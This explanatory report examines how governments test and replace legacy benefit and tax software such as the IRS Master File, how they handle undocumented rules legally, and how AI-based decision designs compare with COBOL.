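An IRS official told Nextgov/FCW in September 2024 that the two systems had a 99% match rate. The official didn't say what unit the IRS counted, which greatly affects what the figure means.

If the 1% mismatch was measured in taxpayers, it would cover about 1.6 million people, since the IRS handles about 163 million individual taxpayers, according to the Treasury Department's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*. If it was measured in fields, the number of people is unknown. With 100 fields per account, for example, the mismatches could fill every field in 1% of the accounts or appear in one field of every account.

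The rate also depends on whether the IRS counted Acceptable Differences as matches, and a missing dash counts as much as a missing refund. An official who hears such a figure should ask how many people's payments or bills would differ, how large the largest difference is, and how many mismatches remain unexplained. The last number is the most useful, because each unexplained mismatch may come from a rule that the people reading the old code missed.

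In her 2022 account of the project, Sieger wrote that billions of rows of data must balance "down to the penny". By that standard, 99% is good progress but not a reason to switch.

### The 2025 pause and the staff losses

The 2025 filing season was supposed to be, in Werfel's words, "the last filing season on the legacy IMF solution". Reuters' *US IRS pauses modernization investments to evaluate AI technology* (2025) reported that in March, in the middle of that season, the IRS announced a "strategic pause" in its technology investments to rethink its approach in light of new AI. GAO found that the IRS had paused all 23 of its modernisation programmes, including the Master File. By June the agency had drafted a list of nine new initiatives to pursue instead.

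The IRS was also losing the people who would have to explain the mismatches. It had about 8,500 technology staff at the start of the 2025 fiscal year, according to Federal News Network's *Nearly 25% of IRS tech workers are gone* (2025). By May, 2,163 had left, a quarter of the department, and MeriTalk reported that the loss over the whole of 2025 was 31%. In March the agency also put 48 senior technology staff on leave, 27 of whom were key managers or people recruited for their expertise, according to TIGTA's *Progress of Information Technology Modernization Efforts for Calendar Year 2024* (2025).

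Government Executive's *Job cuts could throw a wrench in the IRS's plan to modernize* quotes an anonymous employee who described systems that take days to repair "because no one is left who knows how". Anonymous staff aren't neutral witnesses during layoffs. But resolving a mismatch between the old and new systems' results takes someone who can read both programs and knows what the old one was for, and such people were already scarce before the cuts.

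### Did the new engine go live?

In June 2025 two employees told the same reporters that the new engine would go live the following month, as the IRS had planned the year before. One of the employees warned that the engine might be hard to maintain because the contract with a central supplier was ending. It isn't clear whether the switch happened.

Later evidence doesn't settle the question. In January 2026, the IRS was dropping a plan to overhaul much of its old mainframe system and would instead connect its existing systems to each other, according to Bogage's *IRS chief reorganizes tax agency days before filing season*. In a May 2026 privacy assessment, the IRS still called the Individual Master File a core tax processing system, which updates taxpayers' accounts in nightly batches on an IBM mainframe.

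The IRS could have switched to the new engine and still described the system the same way in the assessment, because the engine replaces only two programs. These post transactions to accounts, settle the balances and decide whether to send a refund or a notice, according to an earlier privacy assessment (IRS, 2024). They make up less than a sixth of the Master File's code, so most of the old system would still be running after a successful switch. The Java engine also works in batches and uses the mainframe, and the IRS gave it the same number as the Master File in its inventory of systems.

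The IRS also wrote in 2026 that the Master File "is not an official system of record" for individual tax data. This is probably legal wording, since US privacy law uses the similar term "system of records" for collections of personal data that an agency has to announce publicly. It could also mean that another system has taken over the official accounts.

The safest reading is that most of the Master File is still in use in 2026, and that the two core programs may be running in either language. In the same assessment, the IRS answered "No" when asked whether it had a data dictionary, a list of what each field and code means, on file for the system. Anyone investigating a mismatch would need one, though the IRS may well have it somewhere else.

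Some officials now doubt that replacement is necessary. Michael Faulkender, who was acting commissioner for part of 2025, argued in January 2026 that AI can program in the old languages even if people can't, "so we actually don't need to update code that actually works", according to The Tax Adviser's *IRS IT overhaul set to finish by 2028, former official says*. He has a point about cost, given the $2 billion already spent. But the agency would still have to check every change an AI model made to the old code, and the natural way is again to run the same cases through the program before and after the change. The results should differ only for the taxpayers the change was supposed to affect, and somebody has to know the rules to identify them.

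### Why rare rules escape a test

The IRS wanted to run the old and new systems in parallel for another season, partly to catch as many edge cases (unusual combinations of circumstances) as possible. Most agencies test on far fewer cases than the IRS, so they have a poor chance of catching edge cases.

Suppose a rule affects 1 claim in 2,000, and a tester picks 1,000 claims at random. Each claim has a 1,999 in 2,000 chance of not involving the rule, so the chance that none of them involves it is:

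(1,999 ÷ 2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.61

So 61% of the time, the tester would run all 1,000 claims without once using the rule. The new system could have lost it completely and still match the old one on every claim. To work out how many claims give a 95% chance of including at least one such case, the tester needs the number n for which the chance of missing it falls to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1,999 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 5,990

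If a rule affects 1 claim in N, a random sample of about 3 × N claims is usually enough to include at least one that it affects.

| The rule affects | Chance that 1,000 random claims miss it | Random claims needed for a 95% chance of one case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 claim in 100 | Less than 0.01% | About 300 |
| 1 claim in 2,000 | 61% | About 6,000 |
| 1 claim in 10,000 | 90% | About 30,000 |
| 1 claim in 100,000 | 99% | About 300,000 |

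A system with thousands of rules will have many that rarely apply. If 40 of them each affect 1 claim in 2,000, a test on 1,000 random claims will not trigger about 24 of those rules on average.

Even these figures are too optimistic, since one case may not be enough to reveal a mistake. Suppose 1 claimant in 2,000 lives in location 47. A new program that applies the cap last still gives the right answer for anyone there whose benefit is at least $12 below the cap. If only a fifth of the location's claimants are above that level, the mistake shows up in 1 claim in 10,000, and the tester needs 30,000 claims, not 6,000.

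Running every real case, as the IRS planned to do, removes most of this problem. Among 163 million taxpayers, a rule that affects 1 in 2,000 would come up for about 81,500 of them. But the problem returns if staff investigate only a sample of the mismatches. If they check a random 1,000 out of a million, they have a 61% chance of missing a cause that accounts for 1 mismatch in 2,000. Staff should therefore group mismatches by cause, starting with the fields that differ and the lines of code that ran, and clear the common causes until only unusual ones are left.

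Processing more cases doesn't help test rules that depend on the calendar, either. Sieger mentioned logical paths that the IRS uses only once in ten years. Running both systems in parallel for a full year has a 10% chance of including any one of these paths. An agency can improve the odds by replaying past years through both systems, if it still has the data and rates for each year.

### Choosing cases on purpose

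A tester who knows about a rule can test it directly instead of waiting for a random claim to trigger it. For each condition in the code, the tester writes claims just below the limit, exactly on it and just above it. The cap in the invented program is $503, which corresponds to wages of $13,078. Wages of $13,052, $13,078 and $13,104 give weekly benefits of $502, $503 and $504 before the cap. Testing each wage with location 47 and with another location takes six claims. With location 47, the old program pays $514, $515 and $515, while a version that applies the cap last pays $503 every time. These six claims are as effective as 30,000 random ones at revealing the difference.

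The correct answer for an invented claim comes from the old system, so the agency needs a test copy of that system that will accept claims from people who don't exist. The agency can use the list of rules it extracted from the code to decide which conditions to test, but any rule missing from the list will also be missing from the tests.

A code coverage tool helps testers find missing cases by recording which lines of a program run during a test. If 1,000 random claims include nobody from location 47, the tool will show that line 7 of the old program never ran. The tester can then see that the line needs a test case without knowing anything about location 47. An agency should measure coverage on the new program too, because a line that runs only there may be a rule that somebody made up.

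Some lines of the old code won't run even on a full year of real claims. They may be left over from an expired law, or they may be rules for a kind of disaster that hasn't happened lately. The tester can build a claim that makes each line run, and programme staff can then decide whether the new system still needs the rule. If an agency deletes these lines because nobody uses them, the new system may lack a rule it needs in the next emergency.

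Tests that run every line of code can still miss a mistake. For example, one test claimant is in location 47 with wages of $12,740, and another is in location 12 with wages of $15,600. Together, the two cases run every line that affects the payment. The old program pays them $502 and $503, and so does a new program that mistakenly applies the cap last. The test misses the mistake because neither claimant is in location 47 and also has wages high enough to reach the cap.

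The stricter remedy is to test every combination of conditions. Two conditions have four combinations, but 20 have more than a million, so nobody can do this for a whole benefit system. A slice narrows down which combinations to test by showing which conditions affect the same value. Those conditions need testing together, such as the cap and the $12, which both change the weekly benefit. Conditions that never affect the same result can mostly be tested separately.

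A tester can also check the tests themselves, which programmers call mutation testing. The tester makes a deliberate mistake in a copy of the new program, such as moving the cap or deleting a line, and runs the tests again. If every test still passes, the tests are too weak to catch that kind of mistake.

### Australia's abandoned welfare engine

A failed project in Australia might suggest that a new system can't be made to match an old one. Services Australia, which runs the welfare payment service Centrelink, hired the technology company Infosys to build a new Entitlements Calculation Engine to work out what people were due. The government abandoned it in 2023, after an independent review and about A$191 million in spending.

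The cancellation doesn't by itself show that the new engine got the payments wrong. A replacement can match the old system on every payment and still be unusable because it's too slow, as the IRS's engine was in October 2023, or because the agency can't connect it to the records and screens it has to work with. To conclude that mismatched payments caused the cancellation, we would need to know how many mismatches were left at the end, how many of those had no known cause, and how long staff took to resolve each mismatch. Any agency that gives up on a replacement should publish these three figures to help the next agency judge how hard the job is.

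### The old system can be wrong

According to TIGTA, the engine's outputs had to match those of the system it was replacing for the IRS project to succeed. This is a sensible target while the agency is changing programming languages. If programmers corrected old mistakes during the conversion, every correction would produce mismatches, and staff would have to tell the deliberate ones from the accidental ones. It's simpler either to copy the old behaviour exactly, listing suspected mistakes to correct after the switch, or to correct them in both systems at once so that the results still match.

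But a perfect match shows only that the two systems do the same thing. An exact copy of the 2019 dialysis software would have passed the test on every claim, including those the original got wrong. If a new version had deducted the correct 50 cents for retraining on continuous dialysis, the tester would have found a mismatch on each of those claims and might well have logged it as a defect in the new code.

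The test cases are also biased because they come from the old system's records. Someone who gave up on a crashing website in 2020 left no record, and an applicant whom an early screening program wrongly turned away may never have reached the program under test. The agency could run every claim it has through both systems and find no differences, but it would still learn nothing about these people.

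## What to do when the software and the law disagree

When an agency finds that its old system pays an extra $12 a week in location 47, an official has to decide whether to keep paying it. The $12 may be a real policy whose authority everyone has forgotten, a mistake, or a choice that the law left open and somebody made for a reason nobody remembers.

### From a strange rule to a decision

An agency can handle each mismatch in five steps:

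1. Write one entry for it, with the rule as the code applies it, the published policy, the number of people affected and the amount each gains or loses.
2. Search the statute, the regulations, the manuals and the change requests. Include the versions in force when the line entered the code, because the rule may rest on a law that has since expired. Search court orders, settlements and agreements with other governments too.
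3. Ask legal staff whether the law requires, permits or forbids the result, and whether the agency had to tell the public about it.
4. Give the entry one owner, an official with authority over the policy, and a deadline.
5. Have the owner keep the rule, correct it from now on, or correct past cases as well, and record the reason.

The legal answer and the records together usually show what kind of rule the $12 payment is. If the law requires the payment, it is policy, and the agency only has to write it into the manual. If the law forbids it, it is an error, however old. If the law permits it but no record explains it, its reason is lost. The owner should then treat it like a proposal to start paying $12 tomorrow, because staff can't justify it to a claimant in the next town by saying the computer has always paid it.

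The deadline matters because the software will keep making payments in the meantime. If the owner never decides, the agency keeps the rule without anyone taking responsibility for it. The IRS at least made a decision each time it classed a mismatch as an Acceptable Difference.

### Colorado's incorrect rules

In September 2004 Colorado launched a computer system to decide who got Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and cash welfare. A contractor, EDS, built the software, and state programmers wrote the policy into its "decision tables". Law professor Danielle Citron reports in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system between its launch and April 2007. Her count comes from the state's release notes, which record corrections to the tables, so it probably mixes trivial faults with serious ones.

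Some of the errors were very serious. The system denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that had no basis in law. It turned away pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". It also made mistakes in people's favour, such as giving food stamps to college students who didn't work the required 20 hours a week. An appeals board found that Colorado owed the federal government about $10.9 million for wrongly issued food stamps.

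Officials could classify these rules easily because the law was clear and the code contradicted it, but they were slow to act. The state took about two years to correct the cancer rule, even after a newspaper had reported it. Meanwhile, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get round the system's errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. If the false data stays in the records after the fault is fixed, an engineer who replays those cases through the corrected system will get wrong results and may blame the new code.

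Caseworkers also reviewed the system's results before they became final, but hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations still got through. Citron attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. So an agency shouldn't treat years of staff approval as proof that a rule is right.

### Can a coding mistake be a new policy?

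In the US, an agency that makes a new rule usually has to publish a draft, invite public comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect, a process called notice and comment. Citron argues that programmers who change a policy while coding it have made a new rule without going through this process. The public and elected officials can't see the rule, so they can't object to it or correct it. When someone asked Texas for the data model of its benefits system, the state refused, and its attorney general agreed that releasing it would expose confidential client information. Citron replies that the part of the code containing the policy contains no client information.

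Citron argues that a software mistake can create a new rule because courts look at what an agency does. This matters because the federal definition of a rule covers agency statements "designed to implement, interpret, or prescribe law or policy", and nobody designs a mistake. In one case, a federal appeals court held that the Federal Communications Commission had adopted a new rule because it had followed a policy statement in about 292 of 300 cases. By that reasoning, software that applies a distorted policy in hundreds of thousands of cases has also established a rule.

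The comparison is imperfect because the commission knew about its own policy statement, whereas Colorado's programmers presumably didn't know they had invented an income limit for cancer patients. Citron's argument is more convincing when the code contains a deliberate choice that officials never announced. It is most useful for helping someone with a list of mismatches decide which ones need public notice.

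Citron accepts that programmers always have to interpret policy, and that an agency couldn't write a regulation for every interpretation. She also thinks an agency can correct a plain programming mistake without going through notice and comment. The difficult cases are interpretations that go beyond the existing policy. Colorado's system, for instance, asked people applying for food stamps whether they were beggars. Citron requested the decision tables and the programmers' notes but received only the corrections to the tables, so she couldn't tell whether a programmer or a policy official came up with the question, even though the system was less than four years old.

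A case she cites suggests a practical test. A federal appeals court struck down an Agriculture Department requirement for an eight-foot fence because the height was an arbitrary choice that didn't necessarily follow from the department's regulation. An official can likewise check whether a number in the code follows from the law. Medicare's 21-cent daily dialysis deduction passes because it can be calculated from the 50 cents in the statute. The $12 payment for location 47 fails because the law doesn't mention it, so an agency that wants to keep the payment should expect to have to announce it.

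### Arkansas: the state had to announce its formula

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of help at home a disabled Medicaid recipient would get. In January 2016 the state merged two programmes into ARChoices and began setting the hours with a formula. The Arkansas Department of Human Services explains that CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. Anyone who searched only Arkansas's laws for the formula's origin could miss that condition.

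Seven recipients sued in January 2017. They alleged that the change had cut hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. That November the state's supreme court upheld a temporary restraining order in their favour.

In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department hadn't given the public adequate notice before adopting the formula, which set hours for about 8,000 people (Associated Press, 2018). He barred the department from using the formula until it had properly adopted rules allowing its use. The department proposed an emergency rule, and a legislative council approved it the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Griffen held the department in contempt for "willful defiance" of his order. The state supreme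 court overturned that finding 5 to 2 because it considered the emergency rule to comply with the order, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette later reported.

The recipients therefore won on the issue of public notice, but the department could keep using the same formula. Griffen's order dealt with how the department had adopted the formula, so the department could comply without showing that the hours were enough for anyone.

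Returning to the old method wasn't simple either. The state asked CMS whether it could award hours without the formula, and a federal official replied that the state couldn't let nurses use their discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. An agency that wants to withdraw a rule should check that it is still allowed to use the method the rule replaced.

### Idaho: the state had to show its data

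Idaho sets a yearly budget for each adult with a developmental disability who uses Medicaid to live at home or in the community. In July 2011 the state changed the formula behind the budgets. Many people's budgets fell, and the notices they received gave the new amount without a reason, according to a summary of the appeal by Midpage, a legal research site. The recipients' complaint alleged cuts of up to 42% (ACLU of Idaho, 2019). The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents the recipients, also reports in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets".

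A federal court restored the earlier budgets and ordered the state to hand over documents about its calculations. The court's *Preliminary Injunction* lists several versions of the budget tool, two of them dated four days apart in July 2009. Anyone trying to find out why a budget changed would need to know which version calculated it.

Using the documents and sworn testimony from the state's own staff, the recipients' lawyers examined how the state had built the tool. Judge B. Lynn Winmill described their findings in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2016). The state started with 3,512 records of past participants and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Other records had identity numbers that matched nobody, or impossible amounts, including one budget of $24 million. The statistical software ended up using 733 records, about a fifth of the total. (Winmill wrote that 66% of the sample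 went unused, which seems to leave out the first 1,300.) One region was substantially underrepresented.

The tool started each person at a fixed sum and adjusted it for every answer on an assessment form. One participant started at $24,476.75 for 2011–12. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then adjusted for her other needs. An engineer could have extracted these rules exactly from the code, but the statutes wouldn't have explained them, because the state had derived the tool from its own data. The only way to justify such an amount is to show that the data and the method were sound.

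The state couldn't do that. Its own staff estimated that the budgets were too low for 10% to 15% of the roughly 3,600 people in the programme, or 360 to 540 people. The state knew it needed to recalculate the tool every year but hadn't, and it had never checked how many people got too little. When staff used to review the tool's figures by hand, they raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. Those were probably the budgets that looked too low, so the share of all budgets that needed raising may have been smaller. The state had since abolished the review.

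Winmill ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, which violated their constitutional right to due process. He gave the state 90 days to submit four plans:

- to improve the tool and test it regularly
- to let people see and challenge the assessment behind their budget
- to define "health and safety", the undefined standard that decided appeals
- to make sure that everyone had a suitable person to help them appeal

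In a partial settlement, the state also agreed that participants and the public could inspect its budget formulas, past, present and future.

A programme manager testified that the state had always meant to test the tool regularly, but had stopped all testing and improvement during the case on legal advice. The lawyers may have worried that any correction would look like an admission. Meanwhile, people kept living on budgets the state suspected were too low. If legal staff recommend leaving a rule alone during a lawsuit, the owner should ask them what harm the rule will do in the meantime and how the agency could prevent it.

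Appeals couldn't make up for the missing tests, because many of these participants couldn't read the notice without help. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw had argued in the 1970s that fair hearings wouldn't be enough to make decisions accurate, and that agencies also needed a quality assurance system.

The state agreed to replace the tool and aimed to finish by 2019. The court later set a deadline of June 2022. In March 2025 the state still had no replacement, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held it in contempt (*Memorandum Decision and Order*, 2025). One cause was that the state had chosen an assessment whose publisher wouldn't let recipients see the user's manual, which kept the state from explaining the assessment's rules to them. A judge ruled that keeping the manual from recipients throughout the process "defies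 logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho, and the publisher stopped working with the state.

Idaho's settlement also created the kind of rule that puzzles engineers later. Until the new tool arrives, people can go back to a budget calculated under the pre-2011 system if it is higher. If programmers wrote this comparison into the software without a comment, someone reading the code in 2045 probably wouldn't find its origin in any statute or manual and would have to look in the court file.

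### The case for leaving an old rule alone

Officials may have good reasons to leave an old rule in place even when they can't find the legal authority for it. Correcting the code could harm people who did nothing wrong. Claimants in location 47, for example, may have counted on the extra $12 when they agreed to a rent. Staff may have quoted it in letters, and another programme may use the total payment to calculate something else.

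Putting any law into effect also requires interpretation, so a choice such as dropping the cents is not an error just because nobody wrote it down. An agency that treated every undocumented choice as a fault would never finish correcting its software.

A court may also treat long practice as evidence of what an unclear law means. Citron mentions a case in which the Supreme Court accepted the Labor Secretary's interpretation of a regulation, partly because the Secretary had gained expertise by enforcing it every day. A state could similarly argue that officials who have run a programme for 40 years are likely to understand it.

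That argument works only if somebody held the interpretation. A letter from 1985 explaining that location 47 gets a supplement under a particular section would be good evidence that somebody did. If no official knew about the $12 until an engineer found it, the agency has 40 years of payments but no interpretation behind them. Long practice is also weak evidence against clear wording. If the statute caps the benefit at $503, paying $515 for decades doesn't raise the cap.

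People's reliance on a payment is a stronger reason to let them keep the money they have already received than to keep paying them. The owner can end an unlawful rule without asking for past payments back. An agency can also protect people during a change, as in Idaho's settlement, which lets people return to an older, higher budget while the state works on a new tool.

### What the 12 dollars costs

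Suppose 800 people in location 47 claim benefits each year, and each claims for 26 weeks. The rule costs:

$12 × 800 claimants × 26 weeks = $249,600 a year

Each claimant gets an extra $312 over a full claim. If the rule has run for ten years at that rate, the agency has paid an extra $2,496,000 across 8,000 claims. Suppose also that legal staff have found no authority for the rule.

| Decision | Effect on the agency | Effect on current claimants | Effect on past claimants |
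|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule | Pays $249,600 a year and has to obtain legal authority for it | Keep the $12 | None |
| Correct it from now on | Saves $249,600 a year | Lose $12 a week | Keep what they received |
| Correct past cases too | Saves $249,600 a year and can bill for up to $2,496,000 | Lose $12 a week and may owe for earlier weeks | Owe up to $312 each |

Billing past claimants may bring in little money after expenses. If it costs $100 to trace each person, send the bill and handle the appeal, 8,000 bills cost $800,000. If a third of the people pay, the agency collects $832,000, so it gains $32,000 by sending debt letters to 8,000 people who had trusted its calculation. CMS had an easier job correcting its dialysis payments back to 2017 because clinics send it claims all the time and it could adjust them. The agency should ask its lawyers whether it must recover the money or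 may waive the debts.

A gentler way to correct the rule is to apply the change only to new claims, so that nobody's payment drops partway through a claim. If claims are spread evenly over the year, about 400 people are claiming at any time, with an average of 13 weeks left. Letting them finish on the old terms costs 400 people × 13 weeks × $12 a week, or $62,400.

The owner may also find that only part of the rule is wrong. Suppose the archives contain a valid authority for the $12 supplement, but the law caps every payment at $503. The agency should then keep the supplement and apply the cap last. If this lowers payments for a fifth of the claimants, those 160 people each lose at most $312 a year, and the agency saves at most $49,920.

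The incentives reverse when the old code pays too little. If the law grants the $12 and the software leaves it out, keeping the error saves the agency $249,600 a year, while correcting past cases means paying about $2.5 million and finding 8,000 people. Legal staff should therefore say what the law requires before anyone shows them the cost, and the agency should apply the same policy to past cases whether the mistake favoured the agency or the claimants.

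## Where the rules are when an AI model makes the decision

Colorado, Arkansas and Idaho each had a table, a formula or a set of data that somebody could examine when people disputed their benefits. An agency that uses an AI model may have nothing similar to examine, depending on what it uses the model to do.

An agency can have a model write ordinary code, which then decides the cases. It can also put each case and a written manual in a model's prompt and ask for a decision. Or it can train a model on thousands of past decisions to predict what a human reviewer would have decided, in which case the rules exist only in the weights.

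Model-written code would have a line that adds the $12 for location 47, and an engineer could find that line by slicing. A manual in a prompt would include the $12 if somebody had remembered to write it down. A model trained on past payments would probably predict slightly more for location 47 if enough old claims came from there, but no engineer could find the $12 in its weights.

### Code that a model writes

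The IRS had 126 active AI projects and tools in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Seven were for modernising software, and six were still in development. Several read legacy code, describe what it does and draft a replacement in a modern language. One works on the Business Master File, which holds companies' tax accounts. With these tools, the IRS expects to need fewer people who know the old languages and to modernise sooner, possibly by years. The tools include products from IBM, Amazon and Meta, according to the National Taxpayers Union, a group that campaigns for lower taxes.

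Once the code is running, the program decides each case, as COBOL does, and the model has no part in the decisions. The agency's staff decide whether to accept the program. When the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) planned to have AI rewrite the COBOL behind federal employees' pensions, a spokesperson told FedScoop that in-house staff would be "heavily involved in reviewing and validating" the new code. Moore and DelBene (2025), two members of the House, wrote to the Treasury secretary in December to ask how the IRS was using AI to convert code in the Individual Master File, and how that would affect the accuracy of taxpayers' records.

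Reviewing model-written code is harder than it sounds because there may never have been a person who had what Naur called the theory of the program, as the author of a COBOL program once did. Reviewers can build up that understanding themselves, but only if the agency gives them time to do more than check that the tests pass.

A model can also write code from the policy without reading any old code. Researchers at Georgetown University's Beeck Center asked GPT-4o to do this for public benefits programmes. Their approach could help a new programme, but in an old one it would lose location 47, since no policy document mentions it.

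### A manual in the prompt

Nevada's unemployment agency uses a model to draft rulings on appeals. It began working with Google in September 2023 because it had a backlog of cases and too few referees, the officials who hear appeals, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The software transcribes each Zoom hearing, compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, and recommends a decision. The referee then checks the findings and the sections of law. Nevada didn't train its own model. It uses Google's models through Vertex AI Studio, a service that was expected to cut the review from hours to five minutes, according to TechRadar's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals*.

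Officially, the referee decides, because the referee must approve every ruling before it goes out. In the agency's tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and missed information in some documents. An official told The Nevada Independent that both faults had been fixed, but that teaching the tool to make accurate rulings was "taking a lot longer than we thought".

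How much the referee decides will depend on whether they read the transcript or the draft first. A referee who starts with the transcript can notice that the draft leaves out a witness, which is harder for one who starts with the draft. Colorado's caseworkers also reviewed their system's results, and they approved hundreds of thousands of wrong ones. *Wrong answers, faster*, a piece in The Nevada Independent that criticizes the Nevada tool, says that claimants can't opt out and might not know that the state is using AI on their appeal.

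One example is a prompt used to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of all the VA's contracts, to be finished within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer on the DOGE team, wrote a script that used a commercial language model to pick out "munchable" contracts, his word for ones to cancel. He published the prompt, and ProPublica reviewed it with experts in AI and government procurement.

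Anyone can read the prompt, which is in plain English. It instructs the model to keep contracts that directly support patient care, with examples of such support, and to cancel diversity programmes. But it doesn't define diversity programmes or "core medical/benefits", or explain how to recognise a reasonable price, so the model had to fill these gaps. It flagged office internet service as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". It also flagged the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. It gave the lack of evidence of medical use as its reason, although it had found no information about the contract at all.

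Some of the mistakes happened because the script gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, so the model often judged a contract by its opening pages. Lavingia said he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it. He also said that VA employees reviewed his list and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. VA staff told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decision on particular contracts.

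One list in the prompt starts at number 2. When reporters asked why, Lavingia said he didn't know, but guessed that he had disagreed with a colleague about one of the items. Unless someone kept an earlier draft, nobody can now say what number 1 was. The prompt was at most a few months old, so a prompt in plain English can lose a rule that quickly.

### A model trained on past decisions

Cables are the formal reports that US embassies send to Washington. The government has to declassify historically important ones after 25 years, unless a reviewer finds that an exemption applies. In 2022 the State Department began training a model on cables from 1995 to 1997 that people had already reviewed and labeled "declassify" or "exempt". The model gives each new cable a score between 0 and 1, where a score near 0 means a reviewer would probably have declassified it and a score near 1 means a reviewer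 would probably have exempted it (State Department, 2024).

By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the number that people needed to review by 80%, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). People still check samples, label new training cases, review the cables the model is unsure of and watch for new subjects. So in practice the model decides most of the cables it is sure of. If the 80% applies to all 450,000, about 360,000 cables went without an ordinary human review.

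Timothy Kootz, the official in charge, expects the number of cables to grow fivefold. "Without AI, we simply can't keep up," he said on a sponsored panel (Federal News Network, 2026). If the model still leaves a fifth of the cables to people, fivefold growth will mean they review as many as they did before the model existed (5 × 20% = 100%). The department will need its reviewers for years, but will have far too few to review everything by hand again.

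The exemption categories are still written down, but the model's weights encode how reviewers applied them between 1995 and 1997, including their mistakes and their sense of what was sensitive at the time. The American Historical Association made a similar point when the department moved on to the 1998 cables, since both the events in them and the security concerns of 2023 differed from what the model had learned. If a country's relations with the US improve, a programmer can delete a line of COBOL that treats its cables as sensitive. To change the model, staff have to label new examples, retrain it and test whether it still treats those cables as sensitive.

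Canada's immigration department (IRCC) trains software on past decisions but keeps the rules readable. Its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that the software searches old files for patterns and expresses them as if-then rules. Lawyers, policy experts, migration officers and data analysts review each rule, and the system can't add or change rules on its own. The tools can approve routine applications but never refuse one or recommend refusal. The department says it doesn't decide applications with "black-box" technology, whose logic even data experts don't understand well.

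IRCC also limits where it uses the learned rules. Its *Uses of technology across the department* lists each tool with the source of its rules. When a tool uses learned rules to approve eligibility, an officer makes the final decision. The two tools that can give final approval by themselves, for electronic travel authorisations and for Ukrainians' emergency travel, use only rules that officers wrote.

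Even so, a learned rule of this kind can be readable yet lack an explanation from the start. An officer can see that applicants with certain features get routine approval, but the only reason may be that officers approved similar people before. The department also keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that refused or delayed applicants often can't find out whether automated sorting was used in their case.

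### How each design compares with COBOL

| Property | COBOL | Code a model writes | Manual in a prompt | Model trained on past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people read the instructions? | Yes, if they have the skill | Yes, in a current language | Yes, but not how the model will interpret them | No |
| Does the same input give the same output? | Yes | Yes | Not always | Usually, if it only produces a score |
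| Can the agency keep an exact copy? | Yes | Yes | Of the manual, yes; of the model, only with the weights | Yes, with the weights |
| Who owns it? | Usually the agency | Usually the agency | The agency owns the manual, and usually a supplier owns the model | Depends on the contract |
| Does a change leave a trace? | Yes, if the agency keeps old versions | Yes, if the agency keeps old versions | For the manual, yes; for the model, not in the agency's files | Only as different numbers |

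The answer on repeating a result needs some explanation. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose an appeal is close and the model would rule for the claimant 90% of the time. Two runs on the same appeal would then disagree with this probability:

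2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, or 18%

An engineer can set the software to always pick the most probable token, which removes most of the variation. Some variation can remain because a supplier's servers process many requests together and may add the same numbers in a different order. This changes the last decimal places and occasionally changes the outcome of a close decision.

Getting the same result each time on one file is also weak evidence of fairness. A COBOL program receives a claim as coded fields, so two people with the same wages and location have identical inputs. The model in Nevada receives a transcript. If two claimants left their jobs for the same reason but described it differently, the model could give one of them the same wrong answer every time. An agency should therefore also test pairs of cases that have the same facts in different words.

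### When the supplier changes the model

An agency that puts its manual in a prompt usually rents the model over the internet. The large suppliers publish dates after which older models stop accepting requests, and the agency has to move its manual to a newer model by then. Government COBOL has lasted much longer, partly because an agency that has the code can move it to new hardware, which it can't do with a model that exists only on a supplier's servers.

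Moving the same instructions to a better model doesn't guarantee better results. In Ahmed and Galib's COBOL experiment, two stronger models did worse than a cheap one with the same method. Even where the average improves, a change of model can affect many people. Suppose a state reruns 1,000 old appeals, each of which the claimant should either win or lose. The old model gets 950 right and the new one 960, which sounds like ten improvements. But the number of changed results could be anywhere between these limits:

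| | Old errors the new model corrects | New errors it makes | Appeals with a different result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All its errors are ones the old model also made | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| None of its errors are ones the old model made | 50 | 40 | 90 |

The accuracy figures are identical in both rows. In the second, 40 people who would have got the right result get the wrong one, although no official changed the law or the manual. The state should therefore count and read every changed result before the old model's retirement date. After that, it can't run the two models side by side or rerun a disputed appeal on the model that drafted the ruling. CMS, by contrast, can still check how it paid a dialysis claim in 2018, because it kept the COBOL files.

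A contract can also end while the model still works. GAO found that the IRS cancelled its contract for one of two AI translation tools without consulting the officials responsible for it. Users had valued that tool partly because they could improve its glossary of tax terms, so the supplier's product held a small amount of the agency's knowledge. The tool that the IRS kept had some technical advantages, but the agency's IT staff had been working to add those to the cancelled one.

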